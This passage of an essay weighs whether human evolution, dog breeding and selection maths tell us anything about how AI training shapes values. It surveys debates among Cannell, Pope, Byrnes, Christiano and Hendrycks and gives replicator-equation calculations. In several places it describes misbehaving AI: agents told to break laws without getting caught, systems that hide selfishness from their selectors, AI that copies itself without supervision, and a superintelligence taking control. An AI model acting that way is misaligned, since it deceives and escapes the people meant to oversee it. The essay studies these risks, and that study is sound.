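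Cannell also looks for species whose intelligence led them to stop reproducing. If intelligence regularly broke the link between drives and fitness, we might find the remains of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants that then died out, but he knows of none. However, as far as anyone knows, only humans have built cities, so the record contains one case of technological intelligence and no failures. Cannell notes that people could only be here to look if their own species had survived.

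His critics' main objection was that evolution makes genes more common *relative* to their rivals, rather than maximising the number of copies. A commenter called TekhneMakre imagined two genes. Gene A helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. Gene A spreads to the entire species and gene B disappears, even if the species dies out as a result. Sotala's tree example shows that this can happen in nature, because a trunk helps the plant that has it and harms the plants around it.

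Cannell replied that competition between larger groups counteracts genes like A, and that his argument doesn't depend on the exact score because humans are a success on any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre's example still shows that selection within a species doesn't favour a large population. One of Cannell's critics compared his reasoning to running a search, picking out an extreme result and claiming the search had been for that result all along, which would make every search a success.

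The population figures have become less reassuring since this exchange. One of Cannell's defenders pointed out that women worldwide were having 2.3 children on average, above the usual replacement level of 2.1, at which a population holds steady in the long run. IISD's *global population to peak this century*, a summary of the United Nations' 2024 figures, also gives 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. The UN projects 2.23 for 2026, but Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick adjusted that projection for recent birth registrations and got at most 2.19, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They put the worldwide replacement level at about 2.20, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They acknowledge that the gap is well within measurement error, but on their figures fertility is no longer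 clearly above replacement.

The world's population will still grow for decades because so many people are now of childbearing age. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak at about nine billion around 2056, while the UN's main projection puts the peak at 10.29 billion in 2084. Fertility is already much lower in some countries, such as Thailand, where the fertility rate was 0.87 in 2025. If it stayed there, and replacement in Thailand is about 2.1, each generation would be about 41% the size of the one before, and the grandchildren's generation would be about 17% the size of the grandparents'.

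### Three yardsticks for the human record

Humans plainly depart from fitness if we judge by what individuals aim for. Hardly anyone would take Soares's offers, whether they concern heritable traits or DNA. The possibility claim therefore still holds. The biological half of the content claim also holds, since people value food, company and children for their own sake. The likelihood claim is still supported by only one case. The difference in aims gives the distance claim some support, but that claim also needs Soares's premise that such differences become disastrous when a powerful system acts on them.

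If we count descendants, the result depends on what we compare people with. A man who has two children but could have had two hundred falls far short, and this is the best evidence from humans for the distance claim. The same claim looks weak if we compare humans with other apes, because humans have done extraordinarily well. Falling birth rates don't settle the question, because fitness is relative. If every couple in the world had one child, the population would halve in a generation, but no gene would need to become more or less common. The possibility claim holds on either comparison, because people knowingly pass up descendants they could have had. The likelihood claim again rests on one case, and counting descendants doesn't support the content claim because it doesn't show what people value.

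Cannell's defender added that low birth rates correct themselves, because groups that have more children will eventually outnumber the rest. A critic answered that culture changes faster than genes do, and that no community has proved immune to falling birth rates. Both claims are predictions. Cannell reasonably objects to counting human extinction by AI as evidence that evolution failed, since that assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. For the same reason, optimists can't yet count as evidence a success that depends on the next few centuries going well.

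The survival of the species is the easiest standard to meet, and the one Cannell prefers. He counts only extinction as an alignment failure. Humans have not gone extinct, so by this standard their history does not support the distance claim, or a likelihood claim about failures of that size. The possibility claim still holds, because Cannell agrees that individual people's goals differ from what selection favours. The content claim is unaffected, since a species can survive whatever its members value.

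A reader asked Cannell whether he would call it a success if one superintelligent system took control and cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having the most descendants possible. He said no. He compared it to a single medieval person taking over the world by magic, and estimated a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness. He considered the remaining chance of failure a high risk of doom. His optimism relies on power being spread among many AI systems whose different faults average out, as they do across billions of people.

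## Match the parts of evolution to the parts of AI training

Anyone who uses human evolution to draw conclusions about AI has to decide which part of evolution corresponds to which part of training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare natural selection to the training run and a human being to the trained model. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, compares a single person's lifetime to the training run and natural selection to the engineers who set up the run. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection because a breeder decides what to select for. The same facts about people and animals suggest different conclusions about AI depending on which mapping is used.

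| | Natural selection as training | A lifetime as training | Breeding as training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of the training run | Natural selection over many generations | Learning in one brain between birth and death | Many generations of controlled mating |
| What the process adjusts | The genome | Connections in the brain | The genome |
| Counterpart of reward | Reproductive success | Signals from inborn reward circuitry | The breeder's choice of which animals mate |
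| Who or what decides what earns reward | Nobody | Natural selection, through the genome | The breeder |
| Counterpart of the trained model | A human being | An adult with learned values and habits | A domesticated animal |
| What to expect of learned values | Drives towards things that went with reward in training, which may lead somewhere else in new surroundings | Attachments to whatever the system actually got rewarded for, including its designers' mistakes | Traits that the breeder wants and can see, with side effects in traits nobody checked |

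### Engineers in the place of natural selection

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, begins with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. One algorithm plays the game, taking in the pixels on the screen and putting out moves. A second algorithm edits the first so that it plays better. Evolution also has two layers, since natural selection edits the brain's algorithm by way of the genome. In Byrnes's account, the comparison with evolution assumes three things about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive:

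- An automated search finds the algorithm that does the thinking.
- The search does most of the design work, so engineers look at the result and can't tell how it works.
- The algorithm is intelligent by itself, without the search still running. A person who gets a hard question doesn't have to wait for a few generations of descendants to answer it.

Byrnes doubted that all three would hold. People invented every well-known learning algorithm, and he thinks this is because automated search suits programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises lorries in photographs. A learning algorithm may run for weeks on a supercomputer, but it rests on a few simple principles. He therefore expected engineers to write the learning algorithm and the reward function and leave the rest to training. In his mapping, the genome corresponds to the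 engineers' code, a lifetime to the training run, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained Pac-Man player. The mapping includes no search resembling evolution, because engineers write the code deliberately.

Language models have since come closer to the three conditions than Byrnes expected. Gradient descent produces their inner workings, engineers struggle to explain those workings, and a finished model normally answers questions with its parameters fixed. Byrnes granted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learns in a sense as it processes a text, but he doubted that this would be enough for AGI. His essay is a forecast about engineering. He expected very difficult inner alignment problems whether people or an automated search designed the learning algorithm, so changing the mapping doesn't make AI safe.

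### A billion updates between generations

Pope (2023) put numbers on the two layers in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which argues against a forecast that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead and leave alignment techniques behind, as human abilities leapt ahead of anything natural selection had built. Pope describes one generation of an ordinary animal species. The animals are born, their brains learn throughout their lives, and what they learned is lost when they die. Natural selection makes its own small change only after that, by shifting which genes are common.

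Suppose a brain makes two updates a second, which Pope considers a low estimate, and a generation lasts 20 years. One brain then makes

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

updates for each single update to the genome. Human culture lets some of this learning survive, because parents and teachers pass it on. If only one part in 10,000 gets through, that still leaves about 126,000 brain updates' worth of learning per generation, so Pope puts culture at roughly 100,000 times the speed of biological evolution. The sum assumes that a brain update carries at least as much information as a generation of selection. He thinks it probably carries more.

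AI developers don't copy evolution's process, which would mean training a system from scratch for a billion steps, deleting it, adjusting its starting settings once and beginning again. Pope mentions a method with two levels, an outer one that adjusts the starting settings and an inner one that trains the system from them. The inner level used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner learning. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation in total to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run.

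Pope gave those numbers to explain human *abilities*, but the deletion at the end of each life matters for values too. A child born today inherits reward circuitry much like its ancestors' but not the values they learned, and its brain starts learning again in a world of supermarkets and contraceptives. Pope concludes that modern humans are a new training run on different data, not an old model trained on the savannah and deployed in a city.

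Suppose the owners of the robot that learned to put rubbish in red bins move it to a house with a grey bin, and it carries a can to the red sofa. They learn how its values hold up in new surroundings. If they instead train a second robot from scratch in the new house, and it behaves differently from the first, they learn how training data affects values, but not how either robot would cope with a move. By Pope's account, comparing foragers with city-dwellers is like comparing these two separately trained robots.

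*My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, also from 2023, treats ice cream in the same way. Human ancestors never ate ice cream, so natural selection could not penalise a liking for it. A modern child eats some, gets a reward and learns to like it. The child's learning works normally, but natural selection set up the reward for other foods. By contrast, developers who see a model picking up a bad habit can stop rewarding it or penalise it.

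This is a good objection to using condoms and ice cream as evidence for the distance claim, that the values of a capable system will be far from the intended ones. It doesn't show that AI systems will cope well with new surroundings. Developers usually train a model and then deploy it with its parameters fixed, so a model may face exactly the change that Pope says humans never went through. On his account, human history provides little evidence about what happens then. An adult forager who moves to a city would be a closer case, but even that person would keep learning after the move.

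### What a lifetime of learning suggests

If a human lifetime corresponds to a training run, there are billions of cases to study instead of one. People differ in upbringing, experience and, somewhat, reward circuitry, and researchers can study them now, whereas nobody can observe the evolutionary pressures on early humans. These cases are far from independent, since all human brains learn in much the same way, but the lack of independent cases is an even bigger problem for arguments based on human evolution, which happened only once.

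Pope thinks people's values are quite closely related to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up with dogs and is fond of them probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that enormous power would change that. Blind people presumably miss many of the visual rewards that sighted children get from faces, yet they don't seem to care less about other people. Human concern for others therefore seems to develop even when the rewards that help to form it differ quite a lot.

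People do not pursue reward itself, though. Pope expects that most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their reward circuitry as strongly as possible but also killed someone in their family, because they care about that person. He calls this a form of inner misalignment, and says the human case doesn't make inner alignment look easy. So under this mapping, a trained system usually ends up valuing things other than reward, as the likelihood claim says, and those things used to bring reward, as the content claim says. The distance claim gets less support, because the dog lover's values stay recognisable.

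A reader asked Pope what the target of human learning is supposed to be. If it is "whatever people end up valuing", then people match their target by definition and the comparison is uninformative. One commenter called the target somewhat indeterminate, but guessed that people learn to want things that contributed to fitness in the ancestral environment, such as cooperation, sex and sweet food, and that they match this target fairly well. Another replied that evolution had then only replaced its target with an easier one that it could reach, and asked about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries about wasting the resources of distant galaxies. Regular feedback from food and friends doesn't obviously produce that concern. One reply attributed it to culture, which took thousands of years to produce the idea of a long future that people might affect. But if so, a person's values can end up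 very different from anything that person was ever rewarded for, given enough intermediate ideas.

Comparing natural selection to the engineers still leaves two gaps, as one participant in these debates pointed out. People's values differ from what their reward circuitry rewards, and also from the genetic fitness that the circuitry evolved to promote. An AI system's values could likewise differ from its reward and from what its designers wanted. Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary designer who gives people a taste for sweetness and an urge to explore their surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but the designer is surprised to find people drinking cola and exploring video-game landscapes from the sofa. Optimists reply that real engineers can watch what happens, add training data and change the reward, none of which natural selection could do within a person's lifetime.

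### What a genome can specify

*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) argues that natural selection had a further handicap, because a genome cannot hard-code a fear of death or many other values and biases. Engineers who wanted an AI system to value trees would have a similar problem. They could write a program that counts the trees in the system's own picture of the world, but that picture doesn't exist before training, and afterwards they would have to find the concept "tree" among the network's parameters, which is very hard. Likewise, a child will learn what death is, but the concept probably won't form in a part of the brain that a genome could predict, so no gene can connect it to fear.

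A genome can link reward to the tongue's detection of sugar because the tongue is in a predictable place. To make people want to spread their genes, it would have to link reward to a concept that none of their ancestors had. Natural selection also needs variation. If some early humans had cared about inclusive genetic fitness and others hadn't, selection might have favoured those who cared. But nobody had the concept, so people didn't vary in how much they valued fitness.

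Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks this argument misunderstands how genes build things. In *The heritability of human values*, which uses behaviour genetics (the study of how genes contribute to differences in behaviour) to criticise shard theory, he points out that a genome never has to scan a finished organ and copy its design back into DNA. Genetic variants build slightly different bodies, and the variants that build better ones spread. Miller argues that if genes could produce only what they could locate in advance, there would be no spines, hearts or retinas. Many animals have elaborate defences against predators, such as the extra eyes that help jumping spiders notice an attack from behind. He doesn't think people's inability to imagine how a genome would code for a fear of death is evidence that it can't.

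Defenders of Turner's argument answered that it is about how a brain develops, whereas Miller had attacked it as a claim about what evolution can favour. Babies are born with a blink reflex, and its circuit probably develops from the same genetic recipe in everyone. They aren't born wanting banknotes or fearing death in the abstract, so those must develop with a great deal of help from experience. In one reply to Miller, the writer pointed out that humans have about 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between brain cells, or four billion connections per gene. The writer guessed that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything one adult likes would take millions or billions.

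The number of genes can't settle this, because one gene can apply the same simple rule to a billion connections. But the number does make it implausible that the genome lists adult desires one by one. Turner agreed with Miller that evolution selected for minds that tend to care more about their own group, and denied only that a gene can directly attach a feeling to a learned concept. Pope likewise accepts that inborn circuitry matters a great deal. He expects that a snake with human intelligence, raised and schooled among people, would probably learn to value very different things than people do. Turner's claim is therefore compatible with genetic influence on human values. Natural selection can influence what people value, but only indirectly, through a long process of development.

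Language models don't have this handicap, because pretraining gives them concepts such as honesty and human welfare. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen behaviour that draws on those concepts. But a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

### Replies in defence of the original comparison

Some people who compare natural selection to training think these distinctions don't matter. Natural selection may adjust genes and leave the brain to learn the rest, they argue, but it still favoured genetic fitness and produced creatures that want other things. That is all they need to use evolution as a source of ideas about how training might go wrong.

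In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist uses the comparison with evolution to predict that the goals of the first superintelligence will bear no resemblance to the function its makers trained it on. The optimist answers that experience flatly contradicts this, because engineers routinely train networks for very specific tasks. But engineers see the networks' behaviour, not their goals, so this answer shows at most that training for X regularly produces systems that *do* X.

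*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, an essay replying to Pope, disputes his biology and denies that an animal's learning simply dies with it. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons fire both when the monkey performs a hand movement and when it sees another perform it, which suggests substantial neural machinery for learning by imitation. The essay argues that it would be odd for so many species to have ways of passing on learning yet miss a gain as large as the one Pope describes. It suggests that culture may have started a new kind of search across many brains at once, rather than letting more information pass between generations. A commenter replied that without language, none of these ways of passing on learning can convey much general knowledge about the world.

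This weakens Pope's explanation of why human abilities took off, but it weakens his point about values much less, since a young monkey that copies its mother's way of opening a nut still has to form its own likes and dislikes. The essay defends the original mapping more directly by calling genes and brains a reasonably good match for Hubinger and colleagues' base optimizer and mesa-optimizer. But it adds that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except humans. If that is right, the one exception is also the only species capable of building a civilisation. How reassuring this is depends on whether AI systems will resemble the other animals or humans.

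Pope wrote that to repeat the human case, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective contains no reference to human values, give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. A reader replied that recent language models that reason at great length about hard problems come close. There is some resemblance, because what a model works out during a long chain of reasoning is lost at the end unless something saves it, as an animal's learning is when it dies. However, reinforcement learning scores the result of each chain, whereas natural selection could only act on how a whole life turned out.

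### What breeders got from dogs

Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, chiefly because developers can shape training deliberately. He imagines people breeding humans for friendliness and *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction. He thinks the resulting humans would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of behaviour that humans show today. If the smartest of the friendly ones kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

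Dogs come from a real breeding programme that has been running for ten thousand years or more. They have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and when they look at human faces they release a lot of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Dogs of many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. They behave well around humans in human homes, which is roughly what their breeders wanted. They might look like a failure if judged by how well they spread their genes in any environment, which nobody bred them to do.

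Selective breeding resembles AI training in a way that a human lifetime of learning doesn't, because someone chooses what to reward. Nobody chooses what a human brain finds rewarding, and human brains sometimes reward cruelty, lying and winning a fight. A breeder can reject a vicious animal, and a developer can give a vicious answer a low score. Both also choose the environment in which the animal or model develops. But breeding has the same two layers as natural selection. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, can only pass it on through genes, and can't put the idea of an ideal companion into a puppy's head. Language models learned perfect English from examples, an ability that would be extremely hard to breed into a dog.

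Breeding also has side effects. People bred dogs for flat faces, and the resulting bulldogs and pugs struggle to breathe. A staff member at MIRI, offering a personal view, thought such side effects were the main answer to Christiano, and gave tigers as an example. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't tell orange from green. Selection made them hard for deer to see but left them conspicuous to anyone with human colour vision, because that didn't affect hunting. Likewise, if developers select for behaviour they can check, a model may turn out very strange in ways that no test covers. The staff member expected side effects to be worse in AI, because a breeder starts with a wolf, whose nature is largely fixed, and can change it only so much.

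Critics replied that this repeats the counting argument, and that training seems to favour simple solutions. The staff member accepted that this bias exists but didn't think it was strong enough. They agreed that nobody yet knows which training data would produce the right behaviour everywhere.

Dog breeding doesn't show what happens when the animal becomes more capable than its breeder. Dogs behave well within the options they have, and their owners control the food, the doors and usually the choice of mate. A dog with superhuman intelligence and the feelings dogs have now might love its owner and look after her. It might also notice that humans are often busy or out at work, and build better owners who play all day and never leave the house. A dog that wants an ideal owner behaves much like one that wants its current owner to flourish, as long as that owner is the best available.

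A breeder who was slowly making dogs more intelligent would have time to notice the difference and select against it. Christiano's optimism depends on this kind of continuous supervision, and on breeders still being able to judge what they see. Dogs therefore support the idea that deliberate selection can produce friendly dispositions, and they count against any version of the likelihood claim in which training nearly always fails to produce the intended values. Dogs don't settle the distance claim, because it is about systems that have far more options than they had in training.

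### Selection among AI products

Natural selection might also act on AI literally. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will compete to be used and copied, and that competition will select among them much as it selects among organisms. This claim concerns which models become common once companies and armies have several to choose from, and it does not depend on how training forms a model's values.

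Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires DNA, and web browsers arguably meet all three. Internet Explorer lost its users and disappeared, while the code behind Chrome spread so widely that Microsoft's new browser uses it too.

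Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an organism's own information at others' expense, intentionally or not. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mother will mate again sooner, and infanticide accounts for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon die out. For AI, he imagines one company instructing its agents never to break the law and another instructing its own not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options and will generally make more money, so other companies copy them. An AI system can also spread by merely appearing useful.

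Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions. They point out that dog breeding also meets them, yet it produced meek and obedient animals because people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from mating. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". His premises need only the minimal definition, but his conclusion about selfishness needs blind selection, in which nobody chooses the selection criterion. They call an AI system *domesticated* as long as people control its reproduction, meaning which systems get built, copied and released. They note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

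Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. But competition doesn't have to make products more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI will be harder to regulate, because its uses are so varied and engineers understand its workings so poorly. But farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing anything about DNA. They were still doing the selecting even when the results went wrong, as when a new potato variety turned out to be poisonous.

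Their reply shows that selfishness doesn't follow merely from the presence of selection. It is weaker against Hendrycks's example of the two companies, where the managers knowingly choose the less scrupulous agent because it earns more. Buyers can also be deceived by a product that only seems useful, just as a breeder can't select against a trait that doesn't show. The outcome depends on what buyers and regulators reward and how well they can see what they are getting, and this varies from market to market. For example, air passengers can read about crashes, but a company's customers may never hear about the laws its software broke.

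Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI system that understands how people select it and hides its selfishness. They reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the example can't explain where the selfishness came from. They acknowledge that the system would be no less dangerous if natural selection hadn't made it selfish. They agree entirely with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems begin copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. Those systems would be like domestic animals that had gone feral, and selection would favour the ones best at surviving and spreading, regardless of what their makers had rewarded.

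## Compare selection with gradient updates

Natural selection works through births and deaths, while a training program adjusts the numbers inside one network. Some researchers regard these as two versions of the same process. Part of that idea is mathematical, so one can check it by comparing the equations for the two processes.

### Learning as a kind of selection

Psychologists compared learning with natural selection long before anyone trained a language model. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut cats in small boxes that opened when the cat pressed a bar or slid a latch, and he gave them fish when they got out. The cats generally escaped faster over repeated trials, as Wasserman (2025) recounts in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*. Thorndike thought that escape and food automatically strengthened whatever the cat had done to get them, and that the cats hadn't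 worked out how the latch functioned.

The behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner made this into a general theory. His *Selection by consequences* (1984, first published in 1981) describes natural selection, reinforcement and the evolution of cultures as three kinds of selection by consequences. Mutations produce accidental traits, and those that help survival become more common. Behaviour also varies by accident, and reinforced variations become more frequent. Skinner thought this kind of causation occurred only in living things "or in machines made by living things", so his theory could cover AI training.

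Skinner also pointed out that inherited behaviour worked well only in conditions like those that had selected it. This resembles the weak version of the evolution argument, that behaviour may fail once the context changes enough. But he considered reinforcement a remedy, because it lets an animal acquire behaviour suited to surroundings its ancestors never encountered. So although he grouped natural selection and reinforcement together, he didn't expect them to have the same weaknesses.

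Others in Skinner's field disagree about how closely learning and evolution are related. Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, contrasts Skinner's view with the view that they are a single process repeated at different scales, and with the view that the comparison is misleading because learning mechanisms are themselves products of natural selection. Some formal models treat an animal's possible behaviours as members of a population. In an example from *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, a pigeon pecks a key and gets a food pellet, and the pellet selects pecking over whatever else the pigeon might have done. Borgstede objects that behaviours don't reproduce and die as individual animals do. It therefore isn't obvious what the fitness of a peck would be.

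### Two equations for the same choice

Evolutionary game theory, which applies mathematics to competition between types in a population, describes selection with the *replicator equation*:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of type *i* in the population, $f_i$ its fitness, $\bar{f}$ the average fitness, and $\dot{x}_i$ the rate at which the share changes. A type's share grows if its fitness is above average, and it grows faster the more common the type already is, because every member reproduces.

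The same equation can describe a learner that chooses between options. $x_i$ then becomes the probability of choosing option *i*, and reward takes the place of fitness. Suppose a learner chooses a mediocre option with probability 0.99 and gets a reward of 0.5 for it, and chooses a better one with probability 0.01 and gets a reward of 1. Its average reward is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505. Under the replicator equation, the better option's probability grows at a rate of

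$$0.01 \times (1 - 0.505) = 0.00495$$

Some simple learning rules produce exactly this result. In one of them, the learner moves the probability of whichever option it has just chosen towards 1, by a fraction equal to the reward. It chooses the better option once in a hundred times, and the probability of that option then rises by 0.99. In the other ninety-nine cases it chooses the mediocre option, and the better option loses half of its 0.01. The average change is 0.01 × 0.99 − 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495. (A realistic learner would take a small fraction of these steps.)

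In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, the economists Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that a learning model developed by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller in the 1950s converges to the replicator equation in the continuous-time limit. In a more cautious working-paper version, they give conditions under which the model matches the replicator process, and report that a second effect, "probability matching", appears when those conditions fail. Psychologists use this term for choosing each option about as often as it is rewarded, instead of always choosing the best one.

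Policy gradient methods, which developers use to train neural networks, work differently. A network usually computes a number called a *logit* for each option, and a function called *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

In this formula $y_i$ is the logit of option *i* and $\pi_i$ its probability. The program then changes each logit according to how much a small increase in it would raise the average reward. *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, a 2019 paper mostly by researchers at DeepMind, compares the outcome with the replicator equation. For a single choice, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, give the expected change in the probabilities as

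$$\dot{\pi}_i = \pi_i\Big(\pi_i A_i - \sum_j \pi_j^2 A_j\Big), \qquad A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $A_i$, the *advantage*, is an option's reward minus the average reward. It is 0.495 for the better option and −0.005 for the mediocre one. The better option's probability therefore grows at a rate of 0.01 × (0.00495 + 0.00485), or about 0.000098. That is roughly a fiftieth of its growth under the replicator equation, although the probabilities, rewards and learning rate are the same.

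Under the ordinary gradient, the better option's low probability slows learning in two ways. Raising the logit of an option that the learner almost never chooses hardly affects the average reward, so the program changes that logit only slightly. Softmax then turns this into an even smaller change in probability. Under the replicator equation, each logit rises or falls by the option's advantage, so only the softmax effect remains.

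The gap between the two processes widens as the better option becomes rarer. Solving both equations for the same rewards gives the time the better option needs to reach a probability of one half:

| Starting probability | Replicator equation | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 13 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 13.8 | 1,013 |

Under the replicator equation, each tenfold drop in an option's starting probability adds about the same amount of time before the option becomes common. If the option is rare, the same drop makes that time about ten times longer under ordinary gradient updates.

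Changing how the program measures the size of a step removes this difference. The ordinary gradient is the direction of most improvement per unit of change in the logits, while the *natural gradient* is the direction of most improvement per unit of change in the probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that with the natural gradient, the extra factor of $\pi_i$ cancels and the logits change by the advantage. The probabilities then follow the replicator equation exactly, whereas with the ordinary gradient their update only resembles it.

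Hennes and colleagues wanted this property because the ordinary gradient adapts badly when circumstances change. They illustrated the problem with a coin game in which the learner wins a round by choosing the same side as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the learner has almost stopped choosing tails, so the ordinary gradient raises the probability of tails very slowly. When they added a third action that always loses, the learner's shortfall against always playing tails grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of a learner following a discrete version of the replicator equation stayed constant. They then applied a natural gradient step only at the network's output and left the rest of the training algorithm unchanged. In a bidding game and two simplified versions of poker, networks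 trained this way settled on good strategies faster than those trained with the ordinary gradient.

The replicator equation also simplifies natural selection, since it assumes an infinite population in which no variant dies out by chance. In a real population of 200 animals, a variant carried by 1% has only two carriers, and one bad winter could kill both, however useful the variant is. Rare variants therefore fare worse in evolution than the table suggests, for a reason unrelated to softmax.

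### Ties between motives

To connect the options in the calculation above with the motives at issue in arguments about AI, Barzdukas and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of several policies, each with its own way of behaving across many situations. They suppose that reinforcement learning changes only how often the model acts on each policy, not the policies themselves. The share of any policy that earns less than the maximum reward then falls towards zero, as one would expect from either selection or gradient updates. More surprisingly, when two policies tie for the highest reward, the ordinary gradient widens the lead of the one that was more common at the start.

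For example, suppose that policies A, B and C have shares of 30%, 10% and 60%. A and B both earn a reward of 1, and C earns 0. Under the replicator equation, A stays three times as common as B, so when C has shrunk to about 3%, A has about 73% and B about 24%. Solving the equation for the ordinary gradient gives about 91% for A at the same stage, while B has fallen from 10% to about 6%, even though it earns the highest possible reward.

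Ties like this are central to the case for inner misalignment, as with the robot that trained only with red bins. Hubinger and colleagues based their argument on the number of objectives that fit the rewarded behaviour. In this simplified model, though, the outcome depends less on that number than on how common each objective was when training began. An AI system that mostly acts on the intended motive at the start of reinforcement learning would tend to end up with more of it, but a rare good motive could lose out to a common bad one that earns just as much reward.

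Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They labelled multiple-choice questions "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", using the same questions for both labels, and taught the model to play two characters. "Alice" answers correctly on A and refuses on B, and "Bob" does the reverse. After 1,500 training examples, the model introduced itself as each of them about half the time.

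They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names. The model began calling itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although it had never received a low score on a B question during this stage. The original model had scored 65% in the same setup, so training on A doesn't seem to have taught it anything new about the questions. Instead, it made the model act as Alice, who answers A questions and refuses B questions. Training on B questions instead favoured Bob and ruined the model's performance on A. In a larger version with six labels, the model learned to refuse questions with whichever three labels were missing from its training.

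These experiments show that gradient training can act like selection among policies that a network already contains. But Barzdukas and colleagues put the policies there themselves and made them easy to tell apart, and they acknowledge that natural failures may look different. Ordinary models aren't deliberately given separate policies, and reinforcement learning may change the policies in them as well as each policy's share.

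### The Price equation

The biologist George Price found an equation in the early 1970s that covers far more than the replicator equation does. It describes how the average of any trait changes between one generation and the next:

$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = \operatorname{Cov}(w,\theta) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

$\theta$ is the trait and $w$ is relative fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. The first term is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term averages $\Delta\theta$, the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, over all parents, giving more weight to those that leave more offspring.

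Suppose half the beetles in a wood are 10 mm long and half are 12 mm, so the average is 11 mm. The long beetles leave 1.2 times the average number of offspring and the short ones 0.8 times. If offspring were exactly as long as their parents, the new average would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.2 × 12 = 11.2 mm, so the covariance term contributes 0.2 mm. If a dry summer also leaves every young beetle 0.1 mm shorter than its parents, the second term is −0.1 mm, and the average rises to 11.1 mm.

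Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, argues that the same accounting applies to machine learning. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025), he rearranges the equation into a general form:

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

The force **f** is the slope of performance, or how quickly performance improves as each trait or parameter changes. The metric **M** determines how far a given force moves each trait or parameter. The bias **b** covers changes from other sources, such as the momentum that some training algorithms carry over from earlier steps, and **ξ** is random noise. To get from a population to a single network, Frank imagines the individuals becoming more and more alike until only one set of parameters is left. The statistical slopes then become gradients. Because there is no longer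 any variation between individuals to serve as the metric, some other measure of geometry has to replace it.

Frank describes his law as a universal mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so we can't use it to determine whether natural selection and gradient descent will produce similar motives. Similarly, every bank balance changes by deposits minus withdrawals, but we can't infer from this that two customers spend their money on the same things.

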